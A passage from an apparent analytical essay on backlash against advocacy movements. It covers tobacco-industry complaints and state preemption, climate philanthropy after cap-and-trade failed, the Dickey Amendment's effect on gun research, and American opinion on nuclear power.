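The complaints did more damage than these results suggest. A 1995 Tobacco Institute memo reported that the coalition in Washington State would no longer contact legislators directly while the legislature was in session. In Minnesota, an industry lawyer noticed that local groups were approaching fewer cities. These campaigners stopped using access they still had because they were afraid of breaking rules they did not fully understand.

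For *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control*, Bialous, Fox and Glantz (2001) interviewed the program's managers in all 17 states. The industry had filed formal complaints in four of those states, and the researchers described a "temporary chilling effect" on policy work as a result. Managers in 11 states reported some self-censorship, so those in at least seven states held back without facing a formal complaint. White and Bero (2004), in *Public Health under Attack*, also concluded that the industry's campaign had a chilling effect.

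Neither kind of evidence measures how much policy the movement lost. Managers may not remember accurately why they avoided a fight, and industry consultants had reason to exaggerate their success to the companies that paid them. In Colorado, support for the tax fell from 72% in a spring 1993 poll to 40% in the November 1994 election. The complaints brought campaigners a lot of bad publicity, but the industry also spent more than $5 million against the tax, and the effects of the publicity and the spending are hard to separate.

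The fear faded as the states compared notes and learned what the law allowed. Campaigners in Maine had studied the earlier cases and were ready when the industry brought charges there. Campaigners in New York used the same tactic against Philip Morris, accusing it of illegal lobbying, and won. The National Cancer Institute records that the federal government gave ASSIST an eighth year and then merged it into a permanent national program. Advocates therefore kept their access to the health agencies.

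One part of the campaign against ASSIST did last. In 1994 the Tobacco Institute got Congress to amend the law on federal contracts so that contractors could not use contract money to influence local legislation. The change came too late for the original ASSIST contracts, but it covered their 1998 extension and later federal contracts. Charities could still lobby with their own money.

### How states took tobacco policy away from cities

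Cigarette companies had lobbyists in every state capital, but they could not keep up with thousands of city councils. According to a Tobacco Institute memo, the industry could not physically attend all the hearings in California on some days. A Philip Morris briefing compared the local campaigns to Pac-Man, eating away the company's ability to market cigarettes one piece at a time. 1,006 communities had adopted tobacco control measures by the end of 1995.

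Preemption solved the companies' problem because one state law could cancel or prevent hundreds of local ones. These laws often included weak statewide limits on smoking, which let legislators say they had acted. A Philip Morris executive wrote in 1994 that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states." Three states preempted any local tobacco rules in 1988, and 30 did by 1998, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 11* (2000).

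Tobacco companies would have fought tobacco control anyway, but they had little reason to seek preemption until cities began passing their own rules. Preemption is therefore one of the clearest costs of backlash in the four fights.

Health groups learned to fight these bills. In 1996 legislators introduced preemption bills in 19 states, and only two states passed them. Getting rid of existing laws was much harder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, counted the states that preempted each kind of local rule in CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies*:

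| Local rules preempted | States at end of 2000 | States at end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in workplaces and restaurants | 18 | 12 |
| Tobacco advertising | 18 | 18 |
| Sales to minors | 21 | 22 |
| Any of these | 28 | 27 |

Progress in undoing preemption was limited to smoking restrictions. In 2002 Delaware's legislature became the first to repeal preemption of local smoking rules. Most states that followed did so while passing a statewide smoking law, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws*. Illinois passed a separate repeal, Nevada's voters approved one, and South Carolina's supreme court ruled that state law did not preempt local restrictions after all.

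Campaigners were concentrating on smoke-free laws in those years. According to the CDC, by the time they had shown that states could be persuaded to repeal preemption, local work on advertising and sales to minors had slowed, and the repeals did not spread to those areas. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had also made local advertising limits legally doubtful. The remaining preemption laws thus lasted partly because few people were trying to remove them, much as Freitas-Groff found for policies that pass in referendums.

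Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, followed the laws for longer. In their data, 16 states preempted local smoke-free workplace rules in 1999, and 11 still did in 2021. All five full repeals of preemption came between 2005 and 2008, when smoke-free laws were spreading quickly, and none followed in the next 13 years. The overall decline would imply a half-life of about 40 years if states had repealed these laws at a steady rate, which they did not.

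In some states, many cities passed smoke-free laws once they had the power to do so again. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after it ended. Louisiana went from none to 21. In Mississippi, where the state had preempted only rules for government buildings, the number rose from 13 to 55. But only two localities in Iowa acted after repeal, and none did in Nevada, perhaps because new statewide laws left them less to do. Some cities also acted during preemption where state law still allowed it, for example by banning smoking in parks.

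Preemption may also have slowed the change in public attitudes. Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, found that smokers in states with preemption were less likely to support smoke-free rules, after allowing for differences in taxes, spending and region. They suggest that local debates and living under a smoking ban help change people's minds. Causation could also run the other way, since states whose residents disliked smoking bans may have been more likely to preempt them.

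### The settlement that split the movement

In the spring of 1997 tobacco control advocates gained access to the cigarette companies themselves. The companies faced lawsuits from dozens of states and wanted a national settlement. Matthew Myers, a lawyer at what is now the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined the negotiations. Many of his colleagues learned of the talks only after they had begun.

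The agreement, announced that June, would have cost the companies about $370 billion over 25 years. They would have accepted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on advertising. In return, Congress would have protected them from class-action lawsuits and from punitive damages for past conduct.

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the movement, described the split that followed in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). Myers and several large health charities thought the deal could save many lives and that Congress could improve it. Others, including the researcher Stanton Glantz and the group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, thought no health benefit could justify legal protection for the companies. The two sides formed rival coalitions, and some of Myers's critics treated him as a traitor.

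Congress did strengthen the deal. A bill sponsored by John McCain, whom climate advocates later counted on, would have raised cigarette prices further, and the Senate removed the bill's limits on the companies' liability. By then the companies had abandoned the bill and were spending about $40 million on advertisements that called it a tax increase. In June 1998 the bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed.

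Pertschuk blames the movement's leaders for wasting their best chance at a strong national law. The bill fell only three votes short, and a united movement might have found them. But the advertising campaign and Republican opposition to a tax increase explain the defeat at least as well, and the protection that divided the advocates was no longer in the bill when it failed. The clearest damage was to trust within the movement. Myers had less influence in the negotiations because many of the people he was supposed to represent did not accept that he could speak for them.

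The damage to the tobacco control movement shows a risk of seeking access to companies, though it is not clearly a case of backlash, since much of the anger came from the movement's own members. The climate movement took the same risk with the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), whose private bargaining did little to win over local environmental groups.

### How tobacco control recovered

In November 1998, without waiting for Congress to try again, 46 states settled with the companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement banned cigarette billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and it dissolved the Tobacco Institute, which had organized much of the campaign against ASSIST. It did not give the FDA any new authority, which only Congress could grant.

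Local campaigns also continued where state law allowed them. Mowery and colleagues report that by 2001, 3,292 municipalities restricted smoking in some public places or workplaces, although no state had yet passed a comprehensive ban. By the end of 2010, 25 states had banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. Many did so only after a large number of their cities had acted, which suggests what campaigners lost in states where the law prevented cities from acting.

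The FDA law took longest. The House passed a version in July 2008 with many Republican votes, but the Bush White House threatened to veto it. Obama signed a similar law in June 2009, 11 years after McCain's bill failed. Myers's group led the campaign, and the American Lung Association, which had opposed the 1997 deal, sided with it this time. Philip Morris also supported the law, while some of its competitors opposed it.

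By then most of the movement had evidently got over its quarrel well enough to work together. Since the 1960s federal law had stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, and the 2009 act partly lifted that ban. The act also left them free to pass smoke-free laws and raise tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. But it did not change state preemption, so cities in the 18 states that preempted local advertising rules still could not use the new federal permission.

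### What an election can reopen

Access that depends on who holds office can return quickly. Climate advocates regained access to the EPA within weeks of Joe Biden's inauguration, and a change of president removed the veto threat against the tobacco law. Advocates can lose this access just as quickly, even after winning an earlier fight. According to the Global Tobacco Index (2025), a report on industry influence, the new Trump administration removed the leaders of the FDA's tobacco center and eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health. These cuts were part of much wider staff cuts at the health department, so they are poor evidence that anyone was punishing tobacco control advocates.

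An election restores lost access only if the new members are willing to listen. Hundreds of Republicans have entered Congress since 2010, but very few have been open to limits on carbon emissions, so climate coalitions still lack access to the party on that subject, even though no law bars it.

When a statute closes access, electing a sympathetic government is usually not enough to restore it. Supporters of repeal must also get it on the agenda, assemble a majority and overcome opposition from those who benefit from the law. A statute can protect a movement's gains in the same way, as the 2009 tobacco act did. The administration could dismiss the people who ran the FDA's tobacco center, but the agency kept its legal authority, which a later administration could use.

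Rhode Island and Montana wrote expiration dates into their preemption laws, so Rhode Island's lapsed in 2006 and Montana's in 2009 without a repeal. A movement too weak to stop a preemption bill may still be able to get an expiration date into it, limiting to a few years a loss that could otherwise last for decades.

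## Donor retreat: who left, who stayed and who changed course

Climate donors mostly stayed after the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010. They stopped funding cap-and-trade and moved to other climate work, and within a decade foundations worldwide were giving several times as much to the cause. Tobacco control lost a great deal of money, but largely because donors thought it was winning or state governments wanted the money for something else. The clearest case of backlash driving a funder away comes from outside the four fights. In 1996 Congress frightened the main federal public health agency out of most gun violence research, and dedicated funding did not return until the end of 2019.

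### Four responses to a lost fight

A donor whose side has lost can leave the cause, give less, pay for different work (such as lawsuits instead of lobbying), or keep giving with new conditions. Only the first two are donor retreat, but either of the others can also ruin a particular organization.

However, strict conditions on a grant can have the same effect as leaving. If a foundation keeps funding a group but forbids it to discuss legislation, the campaign for a new law loses that foundation's support.

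Public records rarely show whether a donor has left, stayed or changed course. In early 2025 the Bezos Earth Fund stopped supporting the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans, and the press treated this as a retreat. The fund said a three-year, $18 million grant had ended on schedule. Both accounts could be true, since a donor who has lost interest can wait for a grant to run out.

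### What climate donors paid for before and after 2010

The best records of American climate grants from this period come from two studies by Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar. *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate* (2011) covers nine foundations that had sponsored or followed *Design to Win*, a 2007 strategy report whose leading recommendation was cap-and-trade. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (2018) covers eight of those nine and eleven others.

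| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 9 | 19 |
| Grants | 1,248 | 2,502 |
| Total | $368 million | $557 million |
| Where the money went | US and abroad | US only |
| For cap-and-trade | $39 million | $0.5 million |
| Against coal | $19 million | $42 million |

The two totals don't show whether funding grew or declined, because the samples contain different foundations and both have gaps. The average was about $123 million a year in the first study and $111 million in the second. Nisbet estimated that the first total would exceed $560 million if the missing years resembled the years before them. The second study has figures for only two of the five years for ClimateWorks, a foundation that passes on other foundations' money.

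The two studies are more useful for showing what donors stopped funding. Money for cap-and-trade fell from $39 million to half a million. The first study could count a grant under several headings, while the second counted only its main purpose. This difference exaggerates the fall but can hardly explain a drop that large.

Donors had reason to stop once there was no bill left to support. In GiveWell's *A conversation about climate change at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2013), Hewlett's staff explained that Congress seemed unlikely to pass a comprehensive climate policy, so funders were supporting work in the states, abroad and with federal regulators. Advocates were turning to the same places, looking for officials still willing to listen to them.

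The move to the states was small. State and regional work received about 27% of the American grants in the first study and 32% in the second, and national campaigns still got two thirds of the money.

The increase in spending against coal came mostly from donors who were not in the first study. Of the $42 million, Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave $20 million and the MacArthur Foundation gave $15 million, all to the Sierra Club. The other foundations together gave about $7 million over five years. Nisbet likewise found that the largest funders kept their old priorities, with a quarter of all the money going to renewable energy and efficiency, while smaller funders drove much of the change. So a movement's spending can shift even if few of its donors change their priorities.

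Some changes were also less radical than critics had wanted. Skocpol and others had complained that the climate campaign lacked a popular base, and the foundations in the second study gave $23 million to mobilize the public on climate change. More than three quarters of this went to two large recipients, the Nature Conservancy and a joint project of the national environmental groups. Funding may have become slightly less concentrated. In the first study, 25 organizations received $182 million, just under half of the total. In the second, the top 20 received $230 million, which is about 41% of the total, although Nisbet describes it as more than half.

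The largest recipient changed between the two studies. In the first, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank, received the most, at $34.6 million. In the second, which covered a longer period, it received $10.3 million, and the Sierra Club came first with $48.9 million. Only $2 million out of $557 million went to engaging conservatives and Republicans, although the lack of Republican votes was the movement's main problem in Congress.

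Donors' new priorities were not a retreat, but they may have made another cost of backlash, the partisan split, harder to undo. Nisbet thinks the campaigns against gas drilling and the Keystone XL oil pipeline probably deepened polarization by giving Republican activists something to rally against. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who entered climate politics in these years, spent about $150 million over several elections to mobilize climate voters for Democratic candidates.

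### The billion-dollar bet on ClimateWorks

The defeat did more damage to ClimateWorks, one of the main institutions behind the campaign. The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created it in 2008 and pledged more than $1 billion to it over five years. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to work out where the money would cut emissions most. According to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020), an article on the news site Inside Philanthropy, the plan, nicknamed the "Sudoku", divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors and estimated the possible emissions savings for each combination.

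ClimateWorks invested heavily in the cap-and-trade bill and in the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which ended without a binding agreement. Hewlett and Packard later commissioned a 64-page case study of what had gone wrong. Its author, Gayle Peterson, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust." The study found that ClimateWorks had no clear structure, did not listen well to others and had failed to attract new funders, and that its plan took too little account of changing attitudes and outside events.

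The foundations had some reason to accept this diagnosis, because it blamed the organization's design more than their decision to bet so much on one strategy. But donors seldom want to hear that their own project failed, so the harsh verdict is more credible in a study they paid for. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's president at the time of the rescue, also recalled that ClimateWorks was "sort of coming apart" when he arrived in 2012 (Beasley, *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy*, 2023). ClimateWorks Foundation's *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) gives a gentler account, in which the field had grown by 2012 and the organization had to evolve.

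The founders kept ClimateWorks open and stayed with the cause. In November 2012 about 20 people from the three foundations met to decide what to do next, and their meetings grew into a regular forum for large climate funders. ClimateWorks became mainly a source of research and a place for donors to coordinate, although it still made grants. From 2016 to 2020 it spent between $76 million and $94 million a year, less than half of what the original pledge would have provided. By then it had nearly 40 backers, but Hewlett and Packard were still the main ones.

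For the climate movement as a whole, that reorganization was mostly a change in how donors distributed their money, though staff who lost their jobs in it could reasonably have called it a retreat.

### Did climate giving shrink?

The *Design to Win* report put American foundations' support for its strategies at $210 million in 2007. By 2019 foundations were giving between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion a year to climate work, about twice as much as in 2015, according to ClimateWorks estimates cited by Inside Philanthropy. Estimates that include individual donors are much larger. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts all giving for climate mitigation at between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, and *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) describes the 2024 total as a record.

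Growth in total giving stalled from 2021 to 2022 because a fall in giving by individuals offset a 12% rise in foundation grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023).

Foundations might have given even more if the bill had passed. Rising stock markets also increased their endowments, which would have lifted giving to most causes. But climate's share of all giving worldwide passed 2% for the first time in 2024, so donors having more money doesn't fully explain the growth. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large and lasting retreat caused by the 2010 defeat.

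The worldwide totals could still miss a smaller retreat from American politics, because only 12% of ClimateWorks' funding supported work in the United States in 2020. Figures for a single foundation can also mislead. Beasley reports that Hewlett's climate grants rose more than eightfold, from $21 million in 2011 to $177 million in 2022, but the 2011 figure probably leaves out the $461 million that Hewlett committed to ClimateWorks in 2009, to be paid over five years. Adding about $92 million for 2011 reduces the increase to a little over 50%, before allowing for inflation.

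Donors who stay can do a movement little good if they keep funding the same approach, and some critics thought climate donors had been too loyal. In *The failure of climate philanthropy*, Gunther (2018) notes that two organizations that pass on grants, ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, had taken in $1.3 billion and $940 million respectively since 2008. He faults the funders for failing to build popular support.

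### Why Bill Gates closed a climate policy team

In March 2025 Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organization, laid off dozens of people. Gelles (2025), citing an internal memo and three unnamed sources, reported in the *New York Times* that the cuts covered the European unit, the US public policy team and most of the staff who worked with other climate organizations. Energy Connects' *Bill Gates’ Climate Group Lays Off US and Europe Policy Teams* (2025) gives much the same account. Marshall (2025) reported in *Bill Gates’ clean energy group slashes staff* that Breakthrough was also reducing its climate funding.

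A spokesperson quoted in GeekWire's *Bill Gates’ Breakthrough Energy cuts climate policy team and partnership support* said that Gates's work on clean energy would continue, with a focus on making it reliable and affordable. From Gates's point of view, the cuts were a change of tactics. But investing in a battery company does not pay anyone to press for a policy, so the climate policy movement still lost a major funder.

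Congress repealed much of the 2022 climate law four months after the cuts, so the cuts cannot have been a reaction to the repeal. Heatmap News' *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended* describes Breakthrough as central to passing the law and says the law was losing a powerful defender. The retreat may therefore have made the defeat slightly worse.

The US government's hostility explains the timing better. According to Gelles, Gates judged that the US policy team was unlikely to achieve much while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. But this does not explain why Breakthrough also closed its European unit. Gates's priorities also seem to have been changing. In an October 2025 essay, he urged climate leaders to focus less on near-term emissions targets and more on improving people's lives.

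Other donors had reacted differently to Trump's first election. In 2017 Hewlett announced it would spend $600 million on climate change over the next decade. The following year 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*. A hostile president is evidently not enough to drive climate donors away, and may even attract some.

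It is too early to say whether many donors followed Gates this time, because the ClimateWorks figures published in June 2026 end with 2024, before Trump returned to office. If a wider retreat has happened, the cap-and-trade fight would be at most a distant cause. By helping to tie climate policy to one party, it may have left donors with less reason to fund federal advocacy whenever that party is out of power.

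### Tobacco donors who left after success

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the largest private funder of tobacco control, left while the movement was winning. It started funding tobacco control in 1991 and spent nearly $700 million over about two decades. Its money supported state coalitions and helped create the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. It ended its main program for the state coalitions in 2004, and in 2007 it pledged $500 million over five years to fight childhood obesity.

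This was donor retreat, but I found little evidence that backlash caused it. Smoking was falling, the states had billions from their settlement with the cigarette companies, and the foundation had appointed a new president in 2003. Advocates still needed the money because opponents of smoking bans and higher tobacco taxes remained active.

The 1998 settlement had meanwhile created a new funder, the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative. For its first few years, the cigarette companies had to pay about $300 million a year for public education, and the foundation spent much of this on an anti-smoking advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

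Most of the money then stopped. After 2003 the companies had to continue these payments only if all the participants in the settlement together held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. The companies had raised their prices to cover the cost of settling, and cheaper brands from outside the agreement soon took more than the remaining 0.95%. The foundation lost its main income under a rule the negotiators had agreed to in advance, without anyone needing to campaign against it.

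Under the settlement, the foundation's advertisements also could not attack or "vilify" any person or company. The cigarette maker Lorillard used this clause against a radio advertisement in which a caller offered to sell the company dog urine, since urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Delaware's supreme court ruled for the foundation in 2006, so the condition did not silence it, but the foundation had to spend years defending its right to run such advertisements.

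The settlement put almost no conditions on how the states spent their share. Most used it to balance budgets, build roads or pay for other services, and some sold their future payments to investors for cash. In recent years, states have collected roughly $25 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spent about 3% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The CDC recommends spending about $3.3 billion a year, more than four times as much.

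In 2003 the legislature in Minnesota, which had settled separately, ended a youth campaign against smoking to help close a budget deficit. Within about six months, the share of teenagers whom surveys classed as open to smoking rose from 43% to 53%. The deficit gave legislators a reason to take the campaign's money even if they did not resent the campaigners.

In April 2025 the federal health department dismissed the staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had a budget of about $240 million a year and helped pay for state programs and quit-smoking phone lines. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the department's wider layoffs, and that July a federal judge in Rhode Island temporarily blocked the layoffs at several agencies, including parts of the CDC. The order gave employees some protection, but a judge cannot easily make an administration run a program it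 wants to close. Congress sets the office's budget, so a future administration could rebuild the office without a new law, though it would have to replace the experienced staff who had left.

### How Congress frightened a funder out of gun research

Gun violence research is a better example of a funder leaving because of backlash. In 1993 a team led by the physician Arthur Kellermann reported in a CDC-funded study that people who kept a gun at home were nearly three times as likely to be murdered there. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun rights group, accused the CDC of promoting gun control and pressed Congress to abolish its injury center. Mark Rosenberg, who led the center, had given its critics some help by saying in 1994 that Americans should come to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes.

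The center survived, but in 1996 Congress cut $2.6 million from its budget, the exact amount the center had spent on gun research the year before. Congress then restored the money but earmarked it for research on brain injuries. A clause named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, barred the center from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control."

The Dickey Amendment attached a condition to the CDC's funding without banning gun research. But nobody defined what counted as promoting gun control, and the sponsors of the next budget could punish the whole center if they disliked a finding. The agency's leaders mostly avoided the subject. By 2012 the CDC was spending about $100,000 a year on preventing gun injuries, down 96% from the mid-1990s, according to Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigns for gun control.

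Stark and Shah (2017) compared federal research funding for gun violence with funding for other leading causes of death. Between 2004 and 2015 gun violence received $22 million, while the pattern for other causes predicted about $1.4 billion for the number of people it killed. Violence might attract less research money than cancer or diabetes even without a political fight, so the amendment may not explain the whole gap. Still, gun violence received less than 2% of the predicted amount, and the other causes did not have a powerful lobby trying to stop the research.

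State tobacco coalitions had also censored themselves after the complaints against ASSIST, but they gradually learned from one another what the law allowed. The CDC had less opportunity to learn this. It answered to Congress, which renewed the clause every year, and the gun lobby remained strong. Funding more gun research could have put the agency's money for research on falls, drownings and car crashes at risk. It might have lost nothing, but it could find out only by trying.

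Congress also extended the clause to the rest of the health department in late 2011, after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paid for work on guns. By then Dickey, who wrote the clause, had second thoughts. In 2012 he and Rosenberg, a former opponent, wrote a joint article calling for more research on gun violence. After the school shooting at Sandy Hook that December, Obama ordered the CDC to resume such research and asked Congress for $10 million, but Congress refused. Dickey's change of mind and the president's support were not enough while the members who controlled the budget stayed opposed.

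Other funders replaced some of the money. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago had continued to support gun research, California created a research center with $5 million in 2016, and the investor John Arnold and his wife Laura committed $20 million through their foundation in 2018. But researchers had left the field and spent twenty years studying other subjects, and young ones had good reason not to enter it, so new grants could not quickly make up for the loss of expertise.

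Federal funding returned in two steps. In March 2018, a month after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated in a report accompanying a spending bill that the CDC was free to study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no money for this. Democrats won the House that November, and in December 2019 they secured $25 million in a budget deal, split equally between the CDC and NIH. After adjusting for inflation, this was about six times the 1996 figure of $2.6 million, but still far below what funding for other causes of death would suggest.

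Federal agencies resumed funding gun research without a repeal of the Dickey Amendment, under the same wording that had kept them away since 1996. This suggests that fear of Congress had caused most of the loss. Funding stayed almost completely absent for more than twenty years and then partly returned with one budget deal, rather than recovering gradually as legislators forgot the original dispute.

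## Costs that arrive after a movement wins: nuclear power and GM crops

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) cites a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of Germans supported closing the country's nuclear reactors. When the last three closed in April 2023, 59% told the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong. The questions differed, but the change is too large to be due to wording alone.

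A movement that wins restrictions on a technology, unlike one that loses, may be blamed for what people went without if they come to value the technology, sometimes decades later. Environmental groups have faced this criticism over nuclear power and GM crops, and opponents of AI regulation now repeat it as a warning. So far, the groups have lost some arguments and some prominent supporters because of it, but the losses of money and members that can be traced to it are small.

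### Fifty years of American opinion on nuclear power

In the mid-1970s, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by three to one in Harris polls. By October 1978 the ratio was two to one, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 cut supporters' lead over opponents on building more plants from 26 percentage points to one. By January 1980 the lead had risen to 12 points.

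People had already become warier of living near a reactor. In October 1978 Harris found 56% opposed to a plant in their community and 35% in favor, and a poll soon after the accident found almost the same. Gallup has the longest record on this question, and Gallup (2026) brings it up to date:

| Year | Against a nuclear plant in their area | Not against it, or in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | 42% |
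| 1979 | 60% | 33% |
| 1986 | 73% | 23% |
| 2001 | 63% | 34% |
| 2007 | 59% | 40% |
| 2026 | 53% | 45% |

Chernobyl seems to have done more lasting damage to public support for nuclear power than Three Mile Island. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more reactors and 26% were in favor. Continued use of nuclear energy had more support than new construction. In the mid-1980s, about 60% opposed new plants but 54% thought the country should go on using nuclear energy, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. This difference helps explain why Gallup, which asks about using nuclear energy and not about building more reactors, found 57% in favor as early as 1994.

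Opposition to a local nuclear plant rose by 28 points between 1976 and 1986. Half of that increase had disappeared by 2007, and eight points remained in 2026. But far fewer people now say they have no opinion, and among those who took a side, opposition was 52% in 1976, 76% in 1986 and 54% in 2026, so nearly all of the increase among them is gone. By either measure, the stigma took roughly 15 to 20 years to fall by half. This estimate is crude because the wording changed and the 1986 poll came only two months after Chernobyl, when fear was probably near its peak.

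The effect of the 2011 Fukushima accident is harder to see in American polls. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, support for nuclear energy peaked at 62% in 2010 and still exceeded opposition in 2015. It fell to 44% in 2016, which Gallup attributes mainly to cheap oil and gas, then recovered to 49% in 2019, 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows a similar rise in support for building more plants, from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

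Republicans have consistently favored nuclear power more than Democrats have. Gallup found support of 76% among Republicans and 54% among Democrats in 2009, 65% and 42% in 2019, and 74% and 46% in 2025. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. Pew found a gap of 17 points in 2025, with support up by about the same amount in both parties since 2020. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found a gap of only 10 points on whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, the narrowest for any of six energy sources. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found that 84% of each party thought it important to use nuclear power together with wind and solar to make electricity affordable. Men and women differed much more than the parties did on Gallup's 2026 question, with 61% of men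 and 31% of women wanting more emphasis on nuclear power.

### What changed people's minds

Climate change cannot be the whole explanation, although 40% of the supporters in Pew's survey said they favored nuclear power because it was clean or low in carbon. Rosa reports that in 1999, 55% of people still opposed nuclear power when asked about it specifically as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. Republicans, who worry least about the climate, support nuclear power most.

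Concern about energy supply and prices fits the timing better. Support fell when gas was cheap and rose during the inflation after 2021 and the rush to build data centers. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* similarly claims that support for new plants did not drop until three years after Three Mile Island, once the energy crisis was over. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry, and the Harris figures show an immediate drop. But they also show a quick partial recovery while oil was scarce.

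Most of the 16-point rise in support for nuclear power must have come from people changing their minds, because five years is much too short for one generation to have replaced another. Nor are young adults consistently the most favorable, as we would expect if the stigma were dying out with the people who remember the accidents. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 50% of those aged 18 to 34 favored a local plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. But only 40% of the younger group wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, slightly less than in the older group, and Pew found that Republicans under 30 were 14 points less likely than the oldest Republicans to want more plants.

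### Did activists stop nuclear power?

The environmental writer Mark Lynas once blamed "an anti-nuclear movement that stopped dozens of half-built or proposed reactors". For that charge to hold in the United States, four things have to be true:

1. Utilities would have gone on ordering reactors if nobody had objected.
2. The movement caused delays and stricter rules.
3. The delays and rules made reactors too expensive to build.
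4. The missing reactors would have replaced fossil fuels.

Reactor orders had nearly stopped before most of the protests. They fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Nathan Hultman note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a reply to Lynas and others, that utilities later canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to around 3% after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more and were still building. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to earn anything.

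Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, add that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. This is good evidence that the accident did not kill the industry, but weaker evidence about the activists, who were at work well before then. Devanney, in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, argues that they were still too late, because reactors had become uneconomic by 1975, the year of the first mass protest against nuclear power as such, at Wyhl in Germany. But in 1971 some opponents had already won a court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The ruling forced the federal regulator to rewrite its licensing procedures, and a backlog of licenses followed.

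Opponents of nuclear power almost certainly caused delays. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) describes how protesters and state agencies helped delay California's Diablo Canyon plant by about a decade. California also banned new reactors in the 1970s. Because federal law preempted state rules on nuclear safety, the legislature justified the ban by the unknown cost of storing the waste.

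The most disputed question is how much all this added to costs. Benson compared American nuclear and coal plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s. Where state policy was more liberal by one standard deviation (a moderately large difference between states), nuclear plants cost about 20% more to build, while coal plants cost about the same. If building were simply more expensive in those states, coal plants would have cost more too, so politics probably did make reactors more expensive. But the number of environmental groups in a state, the study's closest proxy for activism, had no clear effect.

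Regulation added costs, whoever was responsible for it. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, published by AEI, cites a 2010 estimate by the regulator's staff that quality-assurance rules alone add 15% to 25% to the cost of construction. It argues that rising costs were a policy choice, since some countries avoided them. Koomey replies that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Many builders also made the mistake of starting work with as little as 10% of the design finished. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

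The causes also made each other worse, which is the best argument for giving activists a large share of the blame. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor, a lawsuit that delays it by a year costs $50 million at an interest rate of 5%, but $150 million at 15%. Opposition was also clearly a large part of why some individual plants failed. The owner of Shoreham, on Long Island, gave it up when it was at least 90% complete, after local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

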